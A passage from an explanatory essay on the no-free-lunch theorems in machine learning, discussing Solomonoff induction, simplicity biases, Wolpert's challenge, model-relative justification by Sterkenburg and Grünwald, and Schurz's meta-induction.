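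The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that a better design can't solve this problem. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. The sequence is computable, so another program predicts it perfectly. Every computable predictor therefore does worse on some sequence than another computable predictor, by an amount that grows without limit.

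Anyone who uses an approximation has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule determines when to stop, Putnam's argument applies to the result. If no computable rule does, a computer can't follow the method.

### A free lunch in classification

A classifier gets no feedback after training, so the bound on total loss doesn't limit its off-training-set error. Lattimore and Hutter therefore proved two separate results for classification.

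The first assumes two labels, 2ⁿ cases, and a training set that contains all but a fixed number k of them. If the target function comes from a normalised version of Solomonoff's distribution and n is large enough, some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2. The proof uses an algorithm that predicts 1 for the unseen cases whenever all the training labels are 1. Otherwise it always predicts the same label, either 0 or 1, chosen to do at least as well as a coin toss on average.

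The function that labels every case 1 has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed value however large n becomes. A function with exceptions among the hidden cases needs a program that also specifies where the exceptions are, and its probability shrinks as n grows. There are only 2ᵏ − 1 such functions, so their combined probability eventually becomes too small to cancel the gain from the first function. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". It shows only that the error is below 1/2 when nearly every case is in the training set.

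Their second result is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that chooses the simplest function that fits the training labels. If a user randomly selects a small share θ of n cases for training, the error on the rest is at most roughly

(2K + c)/(θn),

where K is the complexity of the true function given the cases, and c combines several constants with the complexity of the list of cases. This holds for each target function separately, so it needs no task distribution. But the bound is low only if the function is simple compared with the number of training cases.

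Lattimore and Hutter estimate the constants at around 100 to 500 each. Suppose K and c are both 1,000 bits and the user trains on 10% of the cases. With 1,048,576 cases, the bound on the error rate is about 0.03. With 1,024 cases, it is about 29, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The random selection also matters. Suppose the cases are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first digit. If the training set consists of the first eight strings, all its labels are 0, and the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. A random training set would almost certainly include strings that start with 1. The algorithm is also computable only in the limit, though Lattimore and Hutter suggest replacing K with the output of an ordinary compression program.

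### Which language?

Solomonoff's distribution depends on the programming language. If 00 in the toy language instead printed three 0s and then 1s forever, the next symbol after 000 would be 1 with probability 17/18, whereas in the original language it is 0 with that probability. A general-purpose language could have the same quirk. Ebtekar and colleagues note that, for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable choice of language can distribute the probability in any way.

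Defenders reply that more data removes the problem. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that a user can make the sequence long from the start by putting existing scientific knowledge before the data. This helps, but Sterkenburg points out that for any two versions of the method, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. The damage can also be permanent when a learner chooses its own data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples for AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts on such predictions. With a bad choice of language, AIXI may never explore enough to correct its initial bias.

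Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the two standard defences of the method don't work together, because different versions of it converge only if they are uncomputable, and the computable approximations that people could use need not converge.

One could require a language that is easy to translate into some standard language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone would then have to choose the standard language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead averages over all universal languages. The resulting priors belong to the same family as before, and someone still has to choose weights for the average.

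The constants are another problem. If a neural network's shortest description takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits, the guarantee allows Solomonoff induction to lose 8 million bits more than the network. The labels of CIFAR-10 take only 166,000 bits to write out in full, so the guarantee is useless for that dataset.

A preference for simplicity may not rule out any distribution. Whatever distribution people start with, they can use the coding method described earlier to give its most probable outcomes the shortest descriptions. An eater who is 50% confident that only bowls 2, 3 and 7 are tasty can give that pattern a one-bit description and call it the simplest.

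### Two formulas for three points

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, so that 18 + 1 = 0. They reuse the numbers from their evolution example. An unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict its output for 0.

Most people would choose f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the cubic

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

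fits the same three points, because the product is zero at each of them, and it gives 9.

A statistician might prefer f₁ because it comes from a smaller set of candidates. There are 19² = 361 straight lines and 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Nineteen of those polynomials fit the data, and each gives a different answer for 0. f₁ is the only line that fits, and a fit among so few candidates is less likely to be luck.

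However, f₂ also belongs to a set of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and it is the only one of them that fits. If f₂ is the true function, a learner that uses this set succeeds, while one that uses straight lines fails. The size of a set therefore doesn't determine which small set to start with, although the cubic set looks rigged because Ebtekar and colleagues took its first two terms from a formula they had built around the data. Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't solve the problem in general either. For example, the function that returns 0 for numbers below 10 and 10 for all others is easy to program, but low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

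### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing absolute simplicity with a measure of how accessible a predictor is from the learner's own position. A programmer can easily write a learner that settles on f₁ after the first point. To make it settle on f₂ that early, the programmer would have to build in information equivalent to the other points. Accessibility depends on what someone already has. For example, the words "Text of Hamlet" identify the play for a person who owns a copy, but anyone else needs the whole text.

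In their version, the universal computer has access to a store q of everything available to the learner, such as data, software and the contents of the web. Mq is Solomonoff's distribution for a computer with this access. If q contains a better programming language, a short program can find and use it. A short program can also point to a trained network in q, however large the network is.

Their Theorem 3 compares Mq with any rival predictor p on any data x:

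loss of Mq − loss of p ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

I(p : x) is the information that the rival's code p contains about the data x beyond what is in q, measured by the number of bits p saves in describing x when q is already available. For example, if the data take 10,000 bits to describe with q alone and 9,900 with q and p together, the rival can win by at most 100 bits plus the constant. (The paper uses a longer notation.)

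The older bound depends on the length of the rival's program, whereas this one depends only on how much information the program contains about the data. A billion random digits in the rival's code don't affect this bound if they are unrelated to the data. A rival with the test answers stored in it could win by thousands of bits, but nobody can write that program without having the answers. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to create much such information. An engineer who starts from q therefore can't expect to design a much better predictor.

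This largely answers the objection about constants, since a huge network that is already in q no longer needs a long description. It only partly answers the objection about language, because although learners don't choose what information they have, someone still has to choose the computer that reads it. Ebtekar and colleagues think this choice matters little if people agree on a minimal computer that keeps the constants small.

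The theorem is also weaker than the strong assumption because it doesn't show that Mq is close to the real task distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Mq may predict badly. In that case, no other method available to the learner would do much better.

Theorem 3 also applies only to log loss, while the no-free-lunch theorems are about the number of wrong labels. Suppose an adversary always chooses the symbol to which Mq assigns the lower probability. Predicting the symbol with the higher probability is then wrong every time, but either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Both are very short programs with almost no information about the data, so the bound fails for wrong labels. No computer could generate this sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would occur naturally. For sequences that a computer can generate, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement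 Learning* bounds the number of wrong predictions by the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

### Do AI systems approximate it?

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they call the evidence preliminary. Part of that evidence is a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that wide networks with random weights disproportionately often compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs but aren't the same thing, and it is unclear whether this preference extends to all short programs or what it implies for practical training.

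Grau-Moya and colleagues, also in 2024, trained a network on sequences generated by random programs with a time limit. It learned to approximate Solomonoff induction without any real data. So a network can learn the method when trained to, but this is weak evidence about models trained on human writing. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the training sequences alone can't explain the network's success on new ones. By the no-free-lunch argument, a network could fit all the training sequences and behave arbitrarily on new ones, so the network's own bias must have contributed.

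Language models can also learn a new pattern from the text they are given, without any change to their weights. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) connects them with Solomonoff's method, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes the connection. Models that write out intermediate steps are getting closer to being able to run any program, but that ability doesn't imply a preference for short ones.

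Sterkenburg doubts that the claim means much. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal language and a time limit under which the computer imitates only that predictor. The predictor then counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Even a learner that uses anti-cross-validation would qualify. The claim has content only for a particular language. The store q provides one, but only in principle, because nobody can calculate Mq for a frontier system.

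He makes a similar point about the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, who measured simplicity with a standard compression method. He finds it interesting that their networks favour functions this method compresses well, but he sees no reason to treat that preference as a stand-in for a universal one.

### Does simplicity do the work?

According to Sterkenburg, the guarantees of Solomonoff induction come from giving every computable predictor some positive weight, not from preferring short programs, and other positive weights would give the same guarantees with different constants. He also cites a theorem that the same family of distributions can be defined in equivalent ways that don't obviously involve program length.

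Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, however. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so at most a million programs can have a weight of one in a million or more, and every program beyond some length must have a smaller weight. But this is true in every language, and it doesn't prevent a particular long program from having more weight than a particular short one. With finite data, the weights of individual programs can determine the prediction.

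Any method that a computer can run also lacks Solomonoff induction's guarantee of succeeding on all computable sequences. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks designers would do better to examine which bias their algorithm has and when that bias is appropriate.

Ebtekar and colleagues see a practical use for the ideal as a benchmark. Suppose an image classifier recognises water birds by the water in the background and fails on photographs taken elsewhere. If Mq would make the same mistake, fixing it requires more information. If Mq wouldn't, a better general-purpose algorithm may be possible. The distinction is helpful, but nobody can compute Mq, so researchers would have to estimate its predictions by other means.

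### Simple rules and simple sets of rules

Statistical learning theory has a theorem that favours simplicity in sets of rules, rather than in individual rules. The *capacity* of a set is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. If the capacity is finite and there are enough training examples, every rule in the set probably has nearly the same error on new cases as on the training examples. With infinite capacity, there is no such guarantee. The theorem doesn't assume that the world is simple, and it doesn't guarantee a low error, since every rule in the set may be bad.

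Sterkenburg and colleagues argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that no known theorem does the same for a single rule. A set of rules can have a simple formula and still be extremely flexible. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but infinite capacity. Conversely, a small set of very irregular rules has the same kind of guarantee as an equally small set of straight lines. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that no yes/no classifier is inherently simple in this theory. Flipping the labels of the same cases in every rule of a set may make each rule look completely different, but it doesn't change the set's capacity.

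Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so the sets of rules they choose from are too flexible for the theorem to explain their success. Many researchers say instead that training selects a simple rule from the many that fit the training data perfectly. By "simple" they may mean that the rule is smooth, has small weights or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this is a substantive assumption about which rules are true, and that calling it Occam's razor makes it look like an established principle.

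Goldblum and colleagues used a bound that limits a rule's error on new cases according to the length of its description. The bound works because few rules can have short descriptions in a language chosen before seeing the data, so it is not a counterexample. If that language had a ten-bit name for some irregular rule, the rule would have the same guarantee as any other rule with a ten-bit description. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about related bounds, which are tight only if the rules that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior, and that depends on the learning problem.

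The compression experiments described earlier support that assumption for the datasets Goldblum and colleagues tested, but one kind of simplicity may not suit every field. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that standard networks' preference for simplicity is nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. For example, decision trees and networks that learn smooth functions can both prefer simple rules but make different predictions from the same table.

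## Do these assumptions justify learning algorithms?

No bias suits every problem, not even a preference for simplicity, so the case for any algorithm depends on assumptions about the problems it will be used on. The weak and strong assumptions can explain why an algorithm has worked, as long as they are true. They can also give someone a reason to expect it to work next time, but that reason has to be available before the results are known.

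We can have an explanation without such a reason. Suppose a new technician at the repair shop draws lots to choose the order in which she tries the possible wirings, and the order happens to match the manufacturer's sales figures. The match explains why her predictions turn out well, but she had no reason to expect them to.

### What an explanation of learning has to mention

No algorithm can reliably predict labels assigned by coin toss. An explanation of an algorithm's success must be wrong or incomplete if it would apply equally well to such labels. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *In deep learning, Goodfellow writes in response to NFL*, calls this test the "NFL razor".

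Neural networks are universal approximators, which means that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This property concerns only what a network can represent, so it doesn't explain why networks learn well, although students often think it does and one participant in the discussion admits to having believed it for a while. In the oatmeal example, four target functions still fit the data after six nasty bowls. Being able to represent all four doesn't make a network any more likely than a lookup table to learn the true one.

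The discussion also quotes an explanation that passes, which is that a wide range of tasks, including all the intellectual tasks people can do, may be solvable with very general forms of *regularization*. These are changes to an algorithm that reduce its error on new cases but not on the training examples, such as a penalty on large weights. The explanation passes because it is a claim about the tasks as well as the networks, and it would be false for tasks whose labels were set by coin tosses.

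However, it is easy to pass the test without explaining why one algorithm beats its opposite. The weak assumption names a condition but doesn't explain this, and neither does "The algorithm works on problems that suit it." A useful explanation names a condition that someone can check separately from the algorithm's record. The rotation experiments on decision trees came close to doing this.

### Wolpert's challenge

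Wolpert agrees that the real task distribution is probably not uniform, but he denies that this helps anyone defend a particular algorithm. In a 1996 passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he called it "misguided at best" to say that the theorems don't apply to one's favourite algorithm for this reason.

Two of the earlier oatmeal examples show why. In the first kitchen, the number of tasty kinds out of eight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. In the second, it is always four. In both, the tasty kinds are chosen at random. An eater tries six kinds and uses cross-validation to choose between the majority learner and the minority learner.

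In the first kitchen, cross-validation has an expected error of 2/7 on the last two bowls, and anti-cross-validation has 5/7. In the second kitchen, the figures are reversed. If four of the first six bowls there were tasty, the other two must be nasty, but cross-validation keeps the majority learner, which predicts that they are tasty.

Neither kitchen has a uniform distribution, so an eater who knows only that the distribution isn't uniform can't choose between cross-validation and its opposite. Wolpert (2021) generalizes this in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. For any method of choosing among algorithms, there are task distributions on which the method does worse than guessing and its opposite does better. If all task distributions have equal weight, every algorithm again has the same average error. He concludes that "the burden is on the user of a particular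 learning algorithm" to show that the real distribution favours it.

### The reply from Sterkenburg and Grünwald

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject several steps in this argument, beginning with the uniform average. In an early paper, Wolpert said only that pure reasoning cannot rule out a universe in which all labels are random. It follows that algorithms might all be equal. His 1996 paper makes the stronger claim that there are no a priori distinctions between them. This claim requires a reason to weight all target functions equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald find none.

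Ignorance doesn't single out one probability distribution over target functions. Someone who knows nothing about a kitchen could treat all 256 target functions as equally likely, or could treat all nine possible numbers of tasty kinds as equally likely. Both choices look neutral, but after six nasty bowls, the first gives the seventh a probability of 1/2 of being tasty, and the second gives it 1/8. Philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the idea that ignorance determines a distribution.

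Averaging over distributions only repeats the difficulty. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz agrees in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), where he calls Wolpert's second average just another version of the uniform distribution. He gives the example of an event with an unknown probability p. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the event's overall probability is 1/2.

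That is right for one event, but a series of events is more complicated. If all eight bowls share the same unknown p, and every value of p is equally likely, the result is the first kitchen, where learning works well. Averaging gives the uniform distribution over target functions only if it evenly covers every way of dividing probability among the 256 functions. So "the average over distributions" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which distributions to include, which supports Sterkenburg and Grünwald.

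Their doubts about whether learning problems have objective probabilities count against the weak assumption as much as against Wolpert, though less so if P(f) is just the share of problems that people meet. Standard learning theory doesn't require such probabilities, because it assumes only that the cases and labels within one problem come from some unknown source.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's last objection is about who has the burden of proof. Critics such as Rao, Gordon and Spears, and Giraud-Carrier and Provost, answered Wolpert with a different distribution and so accepted that they had to justify one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should instead have asked Wolpert to justify his.

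Wolpert, replying to a similar criticism from Schurz, says that the theorems make no assumption about which distribution anyone should believe in, and that they are a mathematical tool for finding out what an algorithm can guarantee without assumptions. This account is reasonable, but if it is right, the theorems don't show that a user should regard cross-validation and its opposite as equally good. The user still needs a positive reason to prefer cross-validation, and shifting the burden of proof doesn't provide one.

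### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald look for that reason in what an algorithm receives as input. In the no-free-lunch theorems, an algorithm receives only a training set. They call such an algorithm *data-only* and accept that each one has a bias that needs defending. But many standard procedures also require a *model*, such as a set of candidate rules, which the user supplies for each problem. The bias is then in the model, and the procedure is generic. They argue that such a procedure can only be expected to do as well as possible with whatever model it receives. A proof that it does so is a *model-relative justification*.

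Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Suppose the model contains N rules, and the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases. On average over training sets, the chosen rule's error exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

√(ln N / 2n).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is 1.9 percentage points. The bound holds for any source of examples and any true labels. As in the earlier choice among 100 million models, a long list of candidates raises the bound only a little, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm.

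The opposite of empirical risk minimisation picks the rule with the most training mistakes. By the same calculation, its average error is within 1.9 percentage points of the worst rule's. If the best rule in the model has an error of 5% and the worst has 95%, empirical risk minimisation has an average error of at most 6.9%, and its opposite has one of at least 93.1%.

Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. In its simplest form, the user trains m algorithms on the first half of n examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the second half. The chosen algorithm's expected error exceeds that of the best algorithm trained on the same half by at most √(ln m / n). For 100 algorithms and 10,000 examples, that is 2.1 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation's expected error is within the same margin of the worst algorithm's. The guarantee becomes useless only if the number of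 algorithms grows exponentially with the number of examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cannot imagine a condition that would give anti-cross-validation an interesting guarantee.

These results seem to contradict the theorem that all algorithms tie under the uniform distribution. The bounds count test cases that repeat training cases, which Wolpert leaves out, but this often makes almost no difference. With 40 yes/no attributes, equally common cases and a million training examples, the two measures of error differ on average by less than one in a million.

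Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict differently. Under the uniform distribution, empirical risk minimisation and its opposite both have an expected error of 1/2. Empirical risk minimisation always comes close to the best rule in the model, and its opposite comes close to the worst, so the average errors of the best and worst rules must also be close to 1/2. With 1,000 rules and a million examples, the best rule's error averages at least 49.8% and the worst rule's at most 50.2%. The two procedures tie because the best rule is, on average, hardly better than the worst. Given enough examples, empirical risk minimisation beats its opposite whenever the model's best rule is much better than its worst.

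The second kitchen is consistent with this. "All tasty" and "all nasty" are each right about four of the eight kinds, so neither is a useful rule. Anti-cross-validation does better there only because the score leaves out six bowls, which cover most of the cases.

### Does choosing a model bring back the strong assumption?

A guarantee of nearly matching the best rule in a model is of little use if the best rule is bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that choosing a model amounts to assuming that it contains a rule with an error well below 1/2. This is the strong assumption, made about one problem at a time.

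The local version is easier to defend. A bank that wants to detect fraud needs some reason to think that one of its candidate rules will detect it. The bank doesn't need to know how common fraud detection is among all learning problems, or whether learning problems have probabilities.

The local version can also be tested on the data. Suppose the best of 1,000 rules is wrong on 5% of 10,000 training examples. If the examples are independent draws from the source of the new cases, the same kind of calculation shows that the rule's error on new cases is below 7.4% with at least 99% probability. The bank could therefore use the training set to find out whether its model was any good, without having an opinion beforehand.

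This makes it sound easier to find a good model than it is. If the bank's staff had generated the rules by tossing coins, the test would show that the model was useless but not where to look for a better one. Yet people repeatedly choose models that contain good rules, and a model-relative guarantee doesn't explain how. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Wolpert's question of how we "perform inference so well in practice" when our prior knowledge is so limited, and acknowledge that their account does not yet resolve it. The strong assumption, that people know roughly which rules tend to hold, would be an answer if it were true.

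The bank's reasons for its model also usually come from earlier inferences that had assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. If Sober is right, defending induction need not be circular, but may instead lead to an endless regress in which each assumption rests on an earlier inference.

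Another philosopher, Samir Okasha, finds such a regress less troubling than a circle, because the alternative is to rest all inductive reasoning on one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter. They expect the chain of reasons to lead outside machine learning after a step or two, for instance to a cardiologist's reasons for recording blood pressure, and to end in the general problem of induction. They think the no-free-lunch theorems don't make that problem worse. By contrast, Schurz's *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016) describes the theorem as a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism.

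A generic procedure also depends on assumptions. A reviewer of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's paper objected that empirical risk minimisation itself assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. They accept that one could call this a bias, but attribute it to the way the learning problem is set up, with independent draws from one source. This moves the assumption from the procedure to the problem setup but does not remove it. When a hospital receives tissue samples with an unfamiliar stain, the new cases come from a different source and the procedure's guarantee no longer applies.

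The account fits some algorithms badly. A large neural network can fit even random labels, so its bias depends largely on which of the many fitting rules the training procedure finds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that deep learning has no clean division between model and method. TabPFN is similarly difficult because its user supplies a table but no model. The assumptions in its table generator have to suit many different tables, so the designers need an assumption much closer to the original strong one.

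### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz wants a guarantee that holds in every possible world. In the lecture slides *Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2020) grants Hume that nobody can prove induction to be reliable. He tries to prove the weaker claim that induction is optimal among the methods available to a person. In an unfavorable world, even the optimal method may perform badly.

Ordinary induction projects patterns in past events. *Meta-induction* bases its predictions on the past success of prediction methods. The setting is a series of predictions. At each step, the meta-inductivist sees what m other methods predict, makes a prediction, and then learns the outcome. In Schurz's preferred version, the meta-inductivist

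1. gives each method a score between 0 and 1 for each past prediction and adds these up;
2. gives each method a weight of e^(η × total score), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)) after n predictions;
3. predicts the weighted average of what the methods predict.

Suppose two methods have total scores of 55 and 44 after 99 predictions. Then η is about 0.24 and the weights are in the ratio 13 to 1, so the next prediction is 93% the first method's and 7% the second's.

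After n predictions, the best method's average score exceeds the meta-inductivist's by at most

1.77 × √(ln m / n).

This shortfall is called *regret*. With ten methods, the limit is 27 percentage points after 100 predictions and 2.7 after 10,000. The theorem assumes no task distribution and holds for every possible series of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make the regret as large as possible.

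The theorem does have conditions:

- The meta-inductivist must learn the outcome after each prediction.
- The number of methods must be finite. (A later version lets it grow, but more slowly than exponentially.)
- Predictions between yes and no must be possible, such as 0.7.
- The penalty for an average of two predictions must never exceed the average of their penalties.

If the prediction must be yes or no, the meta-inductivist can choose at random, with probabilities that match the weights. The guarantee then covers the expected score, and it holds only if the outcomes don't depend on the random choices.

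Copying the most successful method so far doesn't work as well as averaging. Suppose one method always predicts "tasty", another always predicts "nasty", and the copier follows the first whenever they are tied. If the bowls alternate, starting with a nasty one, the copier is wrong every time, while each method is right half the time. Averaging avoids this because the weights change gradually.

The theorem alone doesn't show that ordinary induction is better than other methods. If a clairvoyant kept predicting better than scientists, a meta-inductivist would follow the clairvoyant. Schurz therefore adds a second step. Inductive methods have so far had a much better record than their rivals, so by meta-induction we should now rely on them. He argues that this isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction in the first step doesn't depend on past success.

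The guarantee is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Under the uniform distribution, all the available methods do about equally badly, so there is nothing to gain by following the best. For example, with ten methods and 10,000 yes/no outcomes, the chance that any method scores 55% or more is below one in 10²⁰. Schurz points out that for infinite series, the uniform distribution gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction does better than the methods it dominates. He thinks we shouldn't exclude those worlds from the start, since they are the only ones where intelligent prediction can succeed.

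Like Solomonoff induction, the theorem requires feedback, so it doesn't limit the off-training-set error of an ordinary classifier. Sterkenburg has raised a related objection that meta-induction can justify predictions about the near future but not general rules. Schurz (2024) responds in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* with an extended method meant to cover general rules too.

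Doing without assumptions also has a drawback. *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction* explains that algorithms designed for the worst case also work when the data come from one fixed source, but usually with weaker guarantees than algorithms designed for such data. Newer algorithms try to do nearly as well as possible in both settings.

### A different kind of free lunch

Wolpert accepts the mathematics but not Schurz's claim to have solved Hume's problem. The no-free-lunch theorems compare the average performance of two algorithms, each considered separately. Meta-induction's advantage comes from correlations between different algorithms' errors, which these averages don't show.

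A small example shows how this is possible. An eater predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty on each of four days. Each prediction is a number from 0 (nasty) to 1 (tasty), and the loss is its distance from the actual outcome. There are 16 possible series of outcomes. One eater always predicts 1. Another uses a simplified form of meta-induction, which averages the predictions of "always tasty" and "always nasty", weighting each by one plus the number of times it has been right.

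Both eaters have an average total loss of exactly 2 over the 16 series, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But the first eater's loss ranges from 0 to 4, and the second's only from 1.28 to 2.27. The first eater does better on 11 of the series, though never by more than 1.28, while the second does better on the other 5, by as much as 2.72.

Wolpert says that in the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, such differences are no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. A Bayesian who gives all 16 series the same probability and cares only about expected loss will have no preference between the two eaters. Someone for whom four bad mistakes in a row would be disastrous would choose the second. Schurz defends meta-induction partly on these grounds. It reaches high scores when the outcomes follow a pattern that one of the methods can use, and it avoids heavy losses when they don't. Its drawback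 is a small regret at the start.

Wolpert also considers the guarantee weak for real science, because scientists don't revise their theories after every observation and compare only a few. The first point is fair, since the theorem assumes constant updating. The second only partly supports his view, because having fewer methods tightens the bound but also makes it less likely that any of them is good.

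The sharpest disagreement is over which distribution Schurz relies on. Wolpert says that Schurz wants everyone to adopt a prior that makes all frequencies equally likely, as in the first kitchen. He objects that statistical physics successfully uses a prior that makes all arrangements equally likely, and that thousands of experiments contradict the equal-frequency prior.

Schurz replies that he has never expressed a preference for the frequency prior, and that meta-induction does not depend on any particular prior. He adds that people who do favour equal frequencies mean it as a degree of belief held before any evidence, while physicists' distributions describe how physical systems behave. Evidence about gases doesn't show what someone without evidence should have believed. Schurz is right about his theorem, which holds for every series of outcomes. But anyone who expects meta-induction to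 score highly, and not merely to match the best method, must also expect one of the methods to do well, and the theorem gives no reason for that.

Schurz also answers Wolpert's comparison of cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. The comparison assumes that neither method has access to the other's predictions. A meta-inductivist with access to both would soon follow the better one. Over 1,000 kitchens of the second type, with two predictions in each, the meta-inductivist's average loss would exceed anti-cross-validation's by at most 3.3 percentage points. The eater wouldn't need to know beforehand which type the kitchens were.

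Other philosophers have questioned both of Schurz's steps. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that the first step must allow for new prediction methods that keep appearing. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, criticises the move from meta-induction to ordinary induction. *Identification and indetermination in the meta inductive approach to induction* grants the first step for the sake of argument and still finds significant obstacles. *The meta-inductive justification of induction* (2020) is more favourable, concluding that the argument comes "remarkably close" to justifying induction. But the argument must assume that there is such a thing as the inductive or scientific strategy, and that its record is clearly better than its rivals'. Choosing between two learning algorithms is harder, because both count as inductive and their records may be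 nearly equal.

### Simply assuming induction

Giraud-Carrier and Langford assume that induction works and don't try to prove it. In *Do you believe in induction?*, Langford says of this belief only that "we might be right".

This view has some merit. If no belief about the future can meet the standard of proof that sceptics demand, failing to meet it is not a problem specific to machine learning. It is also better to state the assumption openly than to hide it in a claim about the task distribution, because that claim would itself need inductive support.

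But the opposite assumption is just as easy to make. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined someone who always bets against past patterns. This strategy has failed so far, so by its own rule it should succeed next time. This defence is circular, but so is the matching defence of induction. Schurz first tries to break this tie without appealing to either strategy's track record.

"Induction works" is also too vague to support a particular algorithm. A reader's comment under Langford's post arranges possible assumptions roughly by strength:

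- With no assumption at all, a learner loses as much as it wins.
- A learner can assume that all examples come from one fixed but unknown source.
- It can assume in addition that the true rule belongs to a chosen set.
- It can adopt a full prior over the possibilities, which allows fast learning if the prior is right and guarantees nothing if it is wrong in unknown ways.

The assumption that all examples come from one fixed source is a precise version of the idea that the future will be like the past. With independent draws and enough examples, it justifies choosing cross-validation over anti-cross-validation whenever the candidate algorithms differ much in quality. It doesn't justify including decision trees, neural networks or any other particular algorithm among the candidates.
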